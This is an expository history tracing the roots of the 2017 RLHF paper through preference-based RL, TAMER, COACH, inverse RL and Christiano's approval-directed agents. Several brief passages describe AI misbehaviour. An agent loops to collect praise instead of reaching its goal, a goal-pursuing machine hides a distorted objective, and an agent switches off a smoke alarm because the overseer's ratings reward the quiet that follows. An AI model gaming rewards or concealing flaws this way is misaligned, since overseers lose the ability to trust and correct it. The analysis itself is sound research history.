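| Demonstrate | A whole performance by a policy that the program picked for this question | Clips of one to two seconds from the agent's ordinary practice |
| Compare | The expert compares it with his memory of the best one so far | A person compares two clips on a screen |
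| Refit | Adjust the weights of a linear score after each answer | Keep training three neural networks as answers arrive |
| Improve | Search for a new policy, then wait for the next answer | Maximise the predicted reward without waiting |

### Short clips without a reward

Wilson objected to Akrour's first paper because whole performances are slow to watch and hard to judge. In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked for preferences between pairs of short runs that start from the same situation. Most runs lasted 10 or 20 steps. The bicycle runs lasted 300, but the simulator's time steps are so small that this was only a few seconds of riding. The clips in the 2017 paper are broadly similar.

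What Wilson's team did with the answers is very different. They assumed that the person has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever run looks more like it. If $d(\xi,\theta^*)$ is the expected distance between a run $\xi$ and what the target policy $\theta^*$ would have done from the same starting point, the probability that the person prefers run $i$ to run $j$ is

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_j,\theta^*)-d(\xi_i,\theta^*)}{\sigma}\right)$$

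where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve and $\sigma$ measures how noisy the answers are. With $\sigma=1$, a run that is one unit closer to the target wins about 84 per cent of the time.

The program starts with a broad range of possible target policies and uses each answer to update their probabilities. It draws a large sample from the policies that remain plausible and gives the agent the most probable one in the sample. It never learns a reward or uses reinforcement learning. The agent can at best match the target it imitates, whereas an agent that maximises a reward, as in the 2017 design, can find a better way to do the task than anyone had in mind.

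Wilson and colleagues proposed two ways to choose questions. The simpler one draws two plausible policies, runs both from the same starting point and shows the results to the expert if they differ enough. Wilson and colleagues adapted it from query by committee, a 1992 technique for training classifiers. The other estimates how much each possible question would change the program's beliefs and selects the one that would change them most. It usually did slightly better but took about ten times as much computing.

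Wilson's team tested this on four standard control problems. For the car in the valley, 50 well-chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones. For the acrobot, a two-link robot that swings itself into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough, so there was little to gain from choosing them carefully. Careful choice also made almost no difference for the bicycle. That problem depended heavily on where the runs began, because most positions lead to a crash whatever the rider does. The team used only starting points close to balance.

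These results provide little evidence about how well the method would work with people, because an automated expert gave every answer. It compared each run with a near-perfect policy that Wilson's team had designed by hand, and it chose its answers by the same formula that the learner assumed. The learner's model of the expert was therefore exactly right, which would never be true of its model of a human.

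Akrour's team replied in 2014 that Wilson's method needs someone who knows the problem well enough to pick interesting starting points. They also granted that their own long demonstrations made ranking mistakes more likely. Christiano and colleagues kept Wilson's use of clips but took them from whatever the agent was doing, so no one had to choose starting points.

### Ranking actions instead of scoring them

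Some researchers thought that turning preferences into numbers was a mistake. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), cite an earlier medical study that assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death, a number with no medical basis. In robot soccer, a corner kick is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but nobody can say by how much. Chess players mark moves in published games as good, dubious or blunders, which also ranks the moves without giving them numerical values.

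Their framework begins with a user who can compare some pairs of performances, but perhaps not all. For example, if one treatment shrinks a tumour more and another is less toxic, a doctor may have no basis for ranking them. They derive an order of policies from this incomplete order of performances. Roughly, one policy is better than another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to produce that outcome or a better one.

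The algorithm they built from this works as follows:

1. Take a sample of situations and, in each, try out every available action in a simulator.
2. After each first action, let the agent follow its current policy to the end.
3. Compare the results in pairs, and record which action did better in which situation.
4. Train a ranking program that puts the actions in order for any situation, and use its top choice as the new policy.
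5. Repeat until the policy stops improving.

The ranking program contains a small classifier for each pair of actions, so five possible actions require ten classifiers. The action with the most votes ranks first. The program doesn't need a measure of how much better one action is than another. The comparisons come from simulated runs, so the method needs no human judgements, though the framework would also accept comments from an expert.

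Ranking actions directly was an alternative to the 2017 design. It needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen situation, and it suits a short list of actions, such as joystick moves, better than the continuous range of forces a robot's joints can apply. A numerical reward also works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, so Christiano and colleagues could use A2C and TRPO almost unchanged. The drawback is that a reward function puts every pair of clips in order, so it cannot represent the answer "can't tell" for pairs that are incomparable.

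In the slides for a November 2024 talk, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) divides the field into methods that turn preferences into a reward and then apply reinforcement learning, and methods that go directly from preferences to a policy. He puts his own 2014 paper and the 2017 paper in the first group, which he calls the most common type, citing a 2017 survey by Christian Wirth and colleagues. The second group includes Fürnkranz's work and direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. By this classification, the 2017 paper belonged to the main branch of the field and did not start a new one.

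### What was new in 2017

The clearest technical change was the neural reward model. Christiano and colleagues say that Akrour's team assumed a reward built from hand-coded features. That fits the 2014 cart-and-pole experiment, where the score depended on nine bell curves spread over the pole's possible angles and speeds. But in the 2011 and 2012 papers, the program found its own features by clustering the robot's readings, so that nobody had to supply knowledge of the task.

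The number of clusters grows exponentially as they become finer. In 2011, Akrour's team called this the main limitation of their method. Clustering is manageable with a few infrared sensors, but on an Atari screen almost every picture differs from the last in some detail. The clustering program also doesn't use the expert's answers, so it can't identify which details matter. A neural network learns the features and their values together from those answers.

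A neural network can also fit a few hundred answers perfectly and still predict others badly. Much of what the 2017 paper added was meant to prevent this. For each reward model, Christiano and colleagues held back $1/e$ of the answers, about 37 per cent, as a test. They then tuned a penalty on large weights so that the loss on the held-back answers stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest. In the Atari games they also trained the reward model on early comparisons before the agent began to learn, because an agent trained at first on random rewards may learn behaviour that it never unlearns. Averaging three models had a similar purpose. The earlier papers needed such precautions less because their scores were simple weighted sums.

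The timing also changed. Akrour's program stops after each demonstration and waits for the expert to answer. In the 2017 system, the agent keeps running while people judge its behavior and the reward model trains. Stopping for every question would be impractical for an agent that needs tens of millions of steps.

Christiano and colleagues estimated a hundredfold increase in comparisons over earlier work, and the counts in the older papers support that estimate, at least for the Atari games. The harder problems in Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers took 15 to 30 comparisons. Each Atari game took 5,500, about 180 to 370 times as many, while the simulated robots took 700, only 20 to 50 times as many.

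The 2017 tasks were also much harder. Wilson's policies had between 12 and 100 adjustable numbers, and Akrour's problems had at most four state variables or a few dozen states. The 2017 robots had up to dozens of degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues included a simple pendulum among their eight robot tasks as an example of the problems in earlier studies.

The use of human judges is probably the easiest of the paper's differences from earlier work to underrate. Most of the earlier evidence came from rules that simulated an expert and, unlike people, never got tired or misread the task. It was not obvious beforehand that a program could learn a reward from hired contractors' answers. Akrour observes that even in 2024 most research in the field still used simulated users.

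### Was the contribution only scale?

The older papers largely support the 2017 authors' view that their key contribution was scale. Akrour had already used the feedback loop and the learned score, and by 2014 was using reinforcement learning to maximise that score. Wilson had used short clips. The choice formula and the idea of asking for human feedback where the program is unsure were both in common use. Christian Daniel worked on that idea in 2014, and Christiano and colleagues also list a 2015 article by his team among earlier studies of learning from human ratings or rankings.

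The experiments in which Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method support the same conclusion. The two parts that most clearly helped were both older. Akrour's loop had included feedback throughout training since 2011, and Wilson had used clips in 2012. But choosing questions by the disagreement of three neural networks, the 2017 team's own version of an older idea, made results worse on some tasks.

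Later work casts further doubt on choosing questions by disagreement between reward models. According to Akrour, a 2024 method by Hu and colleagues used one reward model, picked questions at random from the agent's most recent behaviour, and did better than the methods it was compared with. He suspects that choosing by disagreement leads to too much exploration, because it favours any clip whose value is uncertain, even one showing behaviour that a good agent would never produce.

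However, these tests don't show how much the most important novelty, the neural reward model, contributed, because Christiano and colleagues never replaced it with a linear one. They also found a new reason to keep collecting judgements during training. Akrour's method did so because each judgement helped to find the next policy. In 2017, further judgements were also needed to correct the reward model as the agent reached new situations. This would be hard to observe in a small problem that takes only 15 comparisons.

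None of these papers combined short clips with a learned reward model. Akrour's team noted in all three of their papers that an expert may dislike only a fragment of a performance, and they left the problem to future work. They proposed to keep showing whole performances and have the program work out which fragment the expert disliked. Wilson's short runs would have made that unnecessary, but Wilson's team did not use them to learn a reward. Combining clips with a reward model means that a person's answer about two seconds of behaviour can guide an agent through hundreds of hours of training.

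The 2017 team was also less concerned than earlier researchers with limiting the number of human judgements. In 2011, Akrour's team wrote that the expert should have to make between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, and the next two papers introduced ways to reduce that number. Christiano and colleagues made each judgement quick and accepted thousands of them. They argued that there was little point in reducing the number much further, since the human labour already cost about as much as the computing. Accepting so many judgements made it reasonable to use a crude method of choosing questions, and the agent no longer had to plan each demonstration. This was a change of approach as well as scale, though a simple one that followed naturally from having cheap contractors and expensive agents.

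Akrour sees the same choices as concessions that the 2017 team made to get the method to work with deep networks. His slides list them: clips taken from the agent's normal practice instead of from policies chosen to be informative, a rough measure of uncertainty, and a simple rule for picking questions. He also says it is unrealistic to expect the 500 or more judgements that current methods need. His objection makes sense for the use he has in mind, a system that advises a farmer on watering and fertilising according to the farmer's own priorities. One farmer will not answer 5,500 questions, and dividing them among contractors would lose the personal preferences that the system is meant to learn.

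In his slides, Akrour treats preference-based reinforcement learning and RLHF as two names for the same thing and describes the 2017 paper as one of the first versions with deep networks. He has an obvious interest in stressing the continuity, and he was speaking seven years after the paper appeared. But the algorithms in the older papers support his claim of continuity in the basic design.

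## What came from human ratings and demonstrations?

By 2017, researchers had trained agents on ratings and demonstrations as well as comparisons. A trainer gives ratings while the agent acts, whereas in a demonstration the trainer does the task and a program works out the goal. Christiano and colleagues cite both kinds of work. They say that they followed Akrour's and Wilson's papers but don't say so of the work on ratings or demonstrations, although several parts of their method had appeared there first.

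### A model of the trainer's praise

The rating system closest to the 2017 paper is TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, first tried it on Tetris, and Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, added a second task and a way to handle delayed ratings. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it has just done and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict these ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

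The prediction is a weighted sum of features $f$, which describe the situation and the action. When the trainer sends a rating $h$, the program changes the weights $w$ as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot f)\,f$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size. If the program predicted 0.2 and the trainer sends 1, the error is 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each weight changes by 0.08 times its feature. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

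In a fast task, it is unclear which action a key press refers to. Knox and Stone's second task was the car in the valley, which Akrour and Wilson also used. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, faster than a person can react. Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds and divided the rating among recent actions accordingly. For example, an action that lasted from 0.45 to 0.3 seconds before the key press covers 0.15 seconds of that 0.4-second range, so it gets 37.5 per cent of the credit. The 2017 system didn't need to estimate delays, because each judgment applied to a specific pair of clips.

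Nine people trained Tetris agents, each practising twice before the run that counted. Knox and Stone told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes for the experiment. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The best of the four other methods Knox and Stone list had reached about 5 lines by then, and needed 120 games to reach 50. But programs that searched for good policies over thousands of games eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

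At least a quarter of the trainers could not program, and none knew how the algorithm worked. Researchers working with ratings had therefore shown by 2009 that ordinary people could train an agent, while the research on preferences relied mostly on simulated experts.

### From the next rating to the whole task

The early TAMER agent considers only the next rating. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action will lead when rating it, so the agent doesn't need to add up future ratings. The 2017 reward model, by contrast, produces rewards that are meant to be added up, so an agent may accept a low reward now for a higher one later.

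In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) treated the predicted ratings as a reward function and had the agent maximise their sum, with each later rating discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the next rating counts. A rating 19 steps away keeps about 0.1 per cent of its value if $\gamma$ is 0.7, and 83 per cent if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

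People tend to give more praise than criticism, so an agent that adds up praise may find a loop of actions that earns a little on every round. It will then avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and the praise. In an earlier experiment, two-thirds of trainers had created at least one such loop. Knox and Stone avoided this problem by sending the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal, and treating the task as one that never ended. In an endless task, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so a general tendency to praise does no harm.

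Knox and Stone tested this on a grid of 30 squares, where people hired online taught a simulated robot to find water by a route of at least 19 moves. Agents did about equally well at every value of $\gamma$ below 1, but those with $\gamma = 0.99$ learned more than the route. Of the 19 agents with this value that learned the task well, 18 could also reach the goal from all ten squares chosen off the route. When the route was blocked, 9 of the 19 found another way, while no agent with $\gamma$ below 0.9 did. Some of the advantage off the route may have come from agents with different values of $\gamma$ visiting different squares in training.

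Knox and Stone did not have the same success with a planning method better suited to large problems. A program can't keep recalculating the value of every situation in a large task, so this method concentrated on squares near the agent. The agent took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 with the original method.

The 2013 version of TAMER already fitted a reward function to human judgements and maximised its sum over time, which is the core of the 2017 method. Christiano and colleagues cite the 2013 paper, Knox's 2012 doctoral thesis and the 2009 paper, so they knew the version of TAMER most like their own method. They cite as many works by Knox as by Akrour's team, but they mention Knox's work as a contrast to their own, so TAMER's influence on their design is uncertain.

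The 2017 team also hid the ends of episodes, making each Atari game one continuous run, to stop the agent from picking up hints about the goal. This also prevents the problem Knox and Stone had found. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the reward's zero point, so if the agent could end an episode early, whether it tried to might depend on an arbitrary constant. The paper gives a different reason for this step and doesn't credit Knox and Stone, so they don't seem to have influenced it.

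### Ratings without a reward model

In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues used ratings directly as the reward. Their program learned to move a simulated robotic arm in response to electrical signals recorded from a person's muscles. The user saw the arm's actual and target positions together, and pressed keys to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. Training lasted 25 minutes (300,000 steps of five milliseconds) and took less than ten minutes of the user's time. Afterwards, the arm stayed on target most of the time, even with muscle signals recorded on another day.

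In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) found that the ratings people give depend on the agent's current policy. A trainer may praise a clumsy first attempt but give nothing for the same attempt an hour later, once the agent has improved. Knox and Stone had suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards in this way, but had not tested it. This is a problem for a program that treats each rating as a fixed fact about an action, because the trainer's earlier and later ratings contradict each other.

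MacGlashan's algorithm, COACH, treats a rating as a judgement of how much better or worse an action was than the agent's usual behaviour. It changes the policy's adjustable numbers $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,h\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in situation $s$. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely, and neither needs a model of the trainer. The team taught several behaviours to a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot. They also argued that COACH settles on a policy that no small change would improve, provided that people rate relative to the current policy. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later found that it can fall short of the best behaviour under all three kinds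 of feedback they studied.

### Why the 2017 team compared clips

Pilarski's and MacGlashan's agents learn only while someone is rating them, which is reasonable for ten minutes with a robotic arm but not for more than 900 hours of an Atari game. Paying someone to watch all of it would cost about 6,700 dollars per game at the minimum wage that Christiano and colleagues used for their own estimate, while the comparisons cost 36 dollars. They thought the expense would be prohibitive even for their simplest tasks. With a reward model, people needed to see only about half a per cent of the agent's experience in an Atari game, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to 275,000 steps.

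The 2017 paper's stated reason for using comparisons instead of ratings is that people are more consistent when comparing. This applied especially to the robot tasks and to new behaviours such as the backflip. The need to limit human effort doesn't explain the choice, since a reward model can learn from either, and TAMER's model also keeps predicting after the trainer has left. MacGlashan's finding suggests one explanation for the consistency, which the 2017 paper doesn't give. A judge whose standards have risen will give the same clip a lower score than before, but can still say which of two clips is better.

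*Deep TAMER* (2017), which extends TAMER to more complex tasks where each situation is described by very many numbers, came too late to be a source. It appeared in late September, more than three months after the OpenAI–DeepMind paper, which it cites.

### Who pioneered human feedback?

Knox and Stone have both since claimed an early place for TAMER in the history of RLHF. In *Brad Knox*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Knox writes that his dissertation "pioneered" RLHF. In a 2023 interview, Sony AI's *Sights on AI*, Stone more cautiously calls Knox "arguably one of the first to pioneer" the area and points to their 2008 paper.

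The dates support Knox and Stone. TAMER fitted a model to human feedback three years before Akrour's first paper on preferences, and by 2013 a TAMER agent was maximising the learned reward over time. But Knox and Stone were speaking after RLHF had become famous, about work they had a stake in. Neither claims that the 2017 team got the method from TAMER.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead describe RLHF as building on preference-based reinforcement learning. They are not neutral either, since one of them, Eyke Hüllermeier, helped write the 2012 framework for ranking actions. Still, their account better matches what the 2017 authors wrote at the time.

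### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program needs a test of whether a reward function explains the demonstration. Let $V_R(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under a reward function $R$. In the basic version that Ng and Russell studied in 2000, $R$ explains an expert's policy $\pi_E$ if no other policy does better:

$$V_R(\pi_E) \ge V_R(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

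Too many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. Doubling a reward that passes gives another that passes. Rewards that fit the same demonstration but represent different goals are more troublesome. Suppose someone walks to work each morning by the shortest road, which goes past a bakery. The walk looks the same whether the person wants to reach the office or smell the bread. If the road closes, a robot that learned the first goal will take another street, while one that learned the second may look for another bakery.

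Among rewards that fit the demonstrations, Ng and Russell preferred those under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't follow from the data. Comparisons can settle some cases that demonstrations leave open, because they can include behaviour that a competent expert would never show. For example, someone shown clips of one walker reaching the office by a side street and another lingering outside a bakery can say which is right.

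Christiano and colleagues objected on more practical grounds that people can't demonstrate every task. For example, nobody can do a backflip with the body of a one-legged robot. A person could try to steer the robot by remote control, but in the paper's robot tasks they would have to choose the force at every joint 10 to 40 times a second.

Knox and Stone had made nearly the same argument in 2009. They pointed out that a robot may have too many moving parts for a simple set of controls, and that flying a simulated helicopter takes an expert, while a trainer only needs to judge the result. The 2017 paper cites theirs, so its authors had probably seen the argument. But they could easily have thought of it themselves, since anyone who tries to operate a many-jointed robot by hand soon notices the problem.

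### Neural networks that learn rewards

By 2016, researchers were using neural networks to learn rewards from demonstrations. The 2017 paper presents itself as part of this "recent trend", and its example from inverse reinforcement learning is *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), by Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel. Their network learns a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Written with rewards, their model gives the probability that an expert produces a particular run $\tau$ as

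$$P(\tau)=\frac{\exp \sum_t r(s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp \sum_t r(s'_t,a'_t)}$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and action at step $t$, and the sum in the denominator covers every possible run $\tau'$. The 2017 choice formula has the same form but only two terms in its denominator, one for each clip. Two terms are easy to calculate exactly. Finn's team had to estimate their much larger sum from sample runs, which they took from a policy that they were training on the learned cost at the same time. New runs corrected the cost, and the corrected cost improved the policy, much as in the 2017 loop.

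The neural reward model, the clearest technical advance over Akrour's work, was new to learning from comparisons but already existed in learning from demonstrations. The 2017 paper cites Finn's paper, but only as part of the trend. This precedent probably made a neural reward model look more feasible, but a team working on Atari games in 2017 would have used neural networks anyway.

The 2017 paper cites Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) for its choice of policy gradient methods, because both papers train an agent on a reward that keeps changing. In Ho and Ermon's method, one network learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that the network mistakes for the expert's. As the agent improves, the network has to detect subtler differences, so the reward changes. Ho and Ermon trained the agent with TRPO,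 a policy gradient method, and it still learned.

### A shared ancestor

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the game in which only the human knows the shared reward, also grew out of inverse reinforcement learning. Russell co-wrote both the 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning and the paper that introduced CIRL. Abbeel, who also co-wrote the CIRL paper, had written with Ng in 2004 on apprenticeship learning, in which a program infers a reward from a demonstration and then trains an agent on that reward.

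Researchers well outside this group used the same ideas. Knox and Stone defined the problem TAMER solves using an idea from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, a task with its reward function removed. The arXiv version of the 2017 paper cites Ng and Russell on inverse reinforcement learning on its first page and first mentions CIRL on its third.

An author in 2017 could therefore write about learning a person's reward function without having taken anything from CIRL, because works that descend from inverse reinforcement learning share that vocabulary. Evidence that CIRL influenced a paper would have to concern something CIRL added, such as treating the human as a player who may act in order to teach the robot.

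## What did approval-directed agents contribute?

Inverse reinforcement learning and CIRL both start from the idea that an agent should find out what a person wants and then pursue it. In an essay first posted on 1 December 2014, Christiano asked whether an agent could instead be useful without pursuing any goal, by taking whichever action a particular person would approve of most.

An approval-directed agent differs considerably from one that maximises a learned reward. But Christiano later wrote about how to train approval-directed agents with little human feedback, and two of those posts describe much of what the 2017 team built.

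### Arthur and Hugh

The essay, of which an early copy survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, concerns a machine called Arthur and a man called Hugh. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles that also carried Christiano's blog. Hugh is the overseer. At each step Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate:

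$$a_T=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{approval}_T(a)\big]$$

Here $\text{approval}_T(a)$ is the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give action $a$ at step $T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is Arthur's expectation of that rating.

Hugh doesn't actually have to rate most of these actions, so he can oversee many machines, and the imagined Hugh can have hours to think, a staff of assistants and powerful computers. He can also judge very small decisions, such as a chess program's choice of which lines to explore, rather than its final move. Christiano thought that a machine making billions of small decisions, each as well as Hugh could after long thought, might end up much smarter than Hugh.

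The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves Hugh thinks are good. It won't play a winning sacrifice if Hugh would still call the move a blunder after studying it.

Christiano gave several reasons for accepting that limit. A designer who builds in a goal has to get it right, because a machine with the wrong goal may never correct it. Arthur can change its own design, its way of reasoning and even its overseer, provided Hugh would approve of the change. Mistakes should also be milder, because if Hugh is tired and rates everything carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly and someone will notice. A machine pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values would have a reason to hide the problem.

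He also thought that the overseer and the agent could improve together. An overseer who judges actions only has to keep up with the current agent, which can help train or advise the overseer of its successor. Judging outcomes instead may mean evaluating the whole future of the world, which requires an extremely intelligent overseer from the start.

In another post, *Abstract approval-direction* on Arbital, Christiano argued that respect for the user's instructions follows almost immediately from approval-direction. He gave the example of an agent considering whether to take its user's brain apart to collect all the information in it. An agent trying to learn the user's goals might see some value in this. An approval-directed agent only has to predict whether the user would approve, which isn't hard.

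Arthur's choices depend much on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggested a heavy penalty for crossing when the bridge will collapse and a light one for being too cautious. If stopping always earns 0.995, while driving earns 1 on a sound bridge and 0 on a failing one, Arthur stops, because driving still has an expected rating of only 0.99. Christiano also suggested that Hugh approve of crossing only when Arthur knows the bridge is safe.

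### Learning from examples

How would Arthur know what Hugh would say? In the easiest case Christiano considered, the programmer already has a system that can answer questions in ordinary English, and simply asks it what rating Hugh would give each action after a few hours' thought. In a harder case, Arthur has nothing to go on except examples of Hugh's ratings:

1. Arthur predicts Hugh's rating for each available action and takes the one with the highest prediction.
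2. Arthur records what its sensors observe next.
3. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any step, including an action that Arthur did not take.
4. Arthur updates its predictions, and the process repeats.

In 2014 Christiano had already described a program that learns a model of human judgement from occasional feedback. TAMER, an earlier agent from 2008, worked in much the same way, though its trainer was a real person with no time to reflect. Christiano doesn't mention TAMER in the essay, and he was interested in what would happen if the machine became very capable.

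In one example from his own work, he had written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, and the rule performed poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice. The model could then decide when to ask him for more labels, which is the idea behind choosing questions by uncertainty.

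Christiano was less comfortable with learning from examples than with the other versions. He was even more doubtful about black-box search, in which a program tries out many possible agents and keeps those that behave well, without anyone understanding how they work inside. He thought there was too little data on approval, and that an agent that earned approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere. By 2016 he had changed his mind, and he wrote in notes added to the essay that black-box search, or gradient descent, could probably produce approval-directed agents. Gradient descent is the method of small repeated corrections used to train neural networks, and Christiano thought that "learning from examples" came closest to it. The change brought his proposal much closer to the machine learning of the time, including the kind of network that the 2017 team used.

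### Making human judgement affordable

An overseer who thinks for hours about each action is too slow to consult often. The Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth*, a profile of Christiano from when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, describes his concern that it might take several hours to properly evaluate a decision the machine had made in a second.

His answer was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a reward for only a small share of its actions and must make good use of the rest of its experience. If evaluating an action takes ten times the resources of choosing one, evaluation uses more resources than the agent itself unless fewer than one action in ten is evaluated.

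Christiano also wrote about what the evaluation should consist of, imagining a smarter agent that rewards a weaker one. He accepted that computing such a reward every time might take far too much computation, and relied on semi-supervised learning to address this. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, on Arbital, he rebuilt the original proposal on episodic reinforcement learning, in which training consists of separate attempts. By then he was treating reinforcement learning as a component and asking what reward to give it.

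Christiano's Arbital post *Efficient feedback* is the one closest to the basic design of the 2017 system. Its running example is a program that answers questions. The usual way to train such a program is to have it imitate human answers. This treats every answer unlike the human one as worthless, so the program can't learn to answer in a plainer style of its own or to admit that it doesn't know. It may also go wrong in a long conversation, because its own mistakes lead to questions that people would seldom ask one another.

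Rating the program's own answers avoids these problems, but old ratings become less useful as the program changes and produces different answers, so people have to supply new ones. Christiano proposed training an evaluator to predict the human ratings while using it to train the answering program. He also proposed directing human attention to the most informative cases. Like the 2017 reward model, the evaluator supplies feedback that people don't have time to give, and it has to keep learning because the agent keeps changing.

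Christiano considered whether the evaluator should learn scores or comparisons. People become stricter as a program improves, so scores would need constant adjustment, whereas a comparison between two answers would still make sense. MacGlashan's later experiments with human trainers also suggested that people become stricter in this way.

Christiano developed the point in *Optimizing with comparisons*, on Arbital. He found it hard to rate a single action because he often had no absolute sense of how good it was. Using the whole scale would require a person to notice small differences in quality and also be extremely consistent, and these requirements conflict. Comparing actions seemed much easier to him. The 2017 paper gives a similar reason for using comparisons.

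The post defines a comparison as a number $C(a,a')$ between −1 and 1, which is positive if $a$ is better than $a'$ and changes sign when they are swapped. To train a program on comparisons, Christiano suggested drawing two outputs from it and adjusting the program so that the first would do better against the second. The second output has to stay fixed during the adjustment, because the average of $C$ over pairs of outputs from the same program is always zero and so can't be improved.

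If each output has a value $V$, and $C(a,a')=V(a)-V(a')$, this procedure looks for the output with the highest value. But people's preferences can also be circular. They may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can represent. Christiano treated the comparison as a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors. If training converges, it converges on a strategy that no alternative can reliably beat. When the three preferences are equally strong, that strategy is to give each answer a third of the time. The 2017 reward model cannot represent circular preferences because it gives every clip a total reward. If it were trained on three equally strong preferences like these, the best it could do would be to give all three clips the same total.

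Comparisons also lose information about how strong a preference is. Someone may prefer crossing the bridge safely to stopping, and stopping to a collapse, without revealing how much worse the collapse is. Christiano thought an agent trained only on wins and losses would still behave well in most of the uses he had in mind.

He described the application he considered most important in one paragraph. One program would learn to predict which of two outputs a human would prefer, and another would learn to produce good outputs by training on those predictions. He expected this to work much better than predicting scores, especially early in training, when all the outputs would be bad.

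The table compares these posts with the parts of the 2017 method.

| Part of the 2017 method | *Approval directed agents* | *Efficient feedback* | *Optimizing with comparisons* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that predicts human judgements | Yes, in "learning from examples" | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons instead of scores | No | Considered | Preferred |
| An agent trained on the model's output | No, Arthur takes the action with the highest prediction | Yes | Yes |
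| Asking people about the most informative cases | Mentioned | Yes | Not discussed |
| Clips of behaviour, with rewards added up over time | No | No | No |

Arbital's copies of the later two posts are undated. Christiano has since dated his first post on training with human feedback to 2015, and he most likely meant *Efficient feedback*, since the post on comparisons refers to an earlier discussion of the same idea. Either way, he wrote both before the experiments. In *Efficient feedback* he calls the approach straightforward but expects that making it work would be "both challenging and informative", which he is unlikely to have written after the paper appeared in June 2017.

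A firmer date comes from slides that Christiano (2017) presented in January 2017, five months before the preprint. In them he described a plan for "bootstrapping" reward functions and named producing the reward function as the key challenge. Under the plan, an expert first trains a weak reinforcement learning agent. The expert and the agent then work together, taking longer over each decision, to find better decisions than either would make alone, and the process repeats. The sample code treats reinforcement learning as a ready-made component.

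The slides list imitation, expert feedback and inverse reinforcement learning as ways to train the first agent, so Christiano had not ruled out inferring goals from behaviour. But people make mistakes, and a program that only observes them has to identify those mistakes before it can infer what they wanted. Feedback partly avoids this difficulty because an overseer can look at a bad result and reject it. The 2017 method is one way to train the first agent with expert feedback. The slides still listed semi-supervised learning as a problem to solve.

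### One step or many

Arthur and the 2017 agent differ most in how they treat the future. Suppose an overseer rates action $x$ 0.4 and action $y$ 0.6, but would rate the step that follows $x$ 0.9 and the step that follows $y$ 0.3.

Arthur compares 0.4 with 0.6 and takes $y$. An agent of the 2017 kind, with a reward model that had learned the same four numbers, adds them up. It gets 1.3 for $x$ and 0.9 for $y$, and takes $x$. Discounting later rewards makes no difference unless the discount is severe. If the agent multiplies the second reward by $\gamma$, it still prefers $x$ when

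$$0.4+0.9\gamma>0.6+0.3\gamma,$$

which holds for any $\gamma$ above one third.

Which choice is better depends on why the overseer preferred $y$. He may not have seen where $x$ would lead, as with the chess sacrifice, in which case the 2017 agent has found a plan he missed. But he may have had a good reason. If $x$ means switching off a smoke alarm, an overseer who sees only the quiet kitchen at the next step may rate that step highly, but Arthur would leave the alarm on because the overseer preferred that action.

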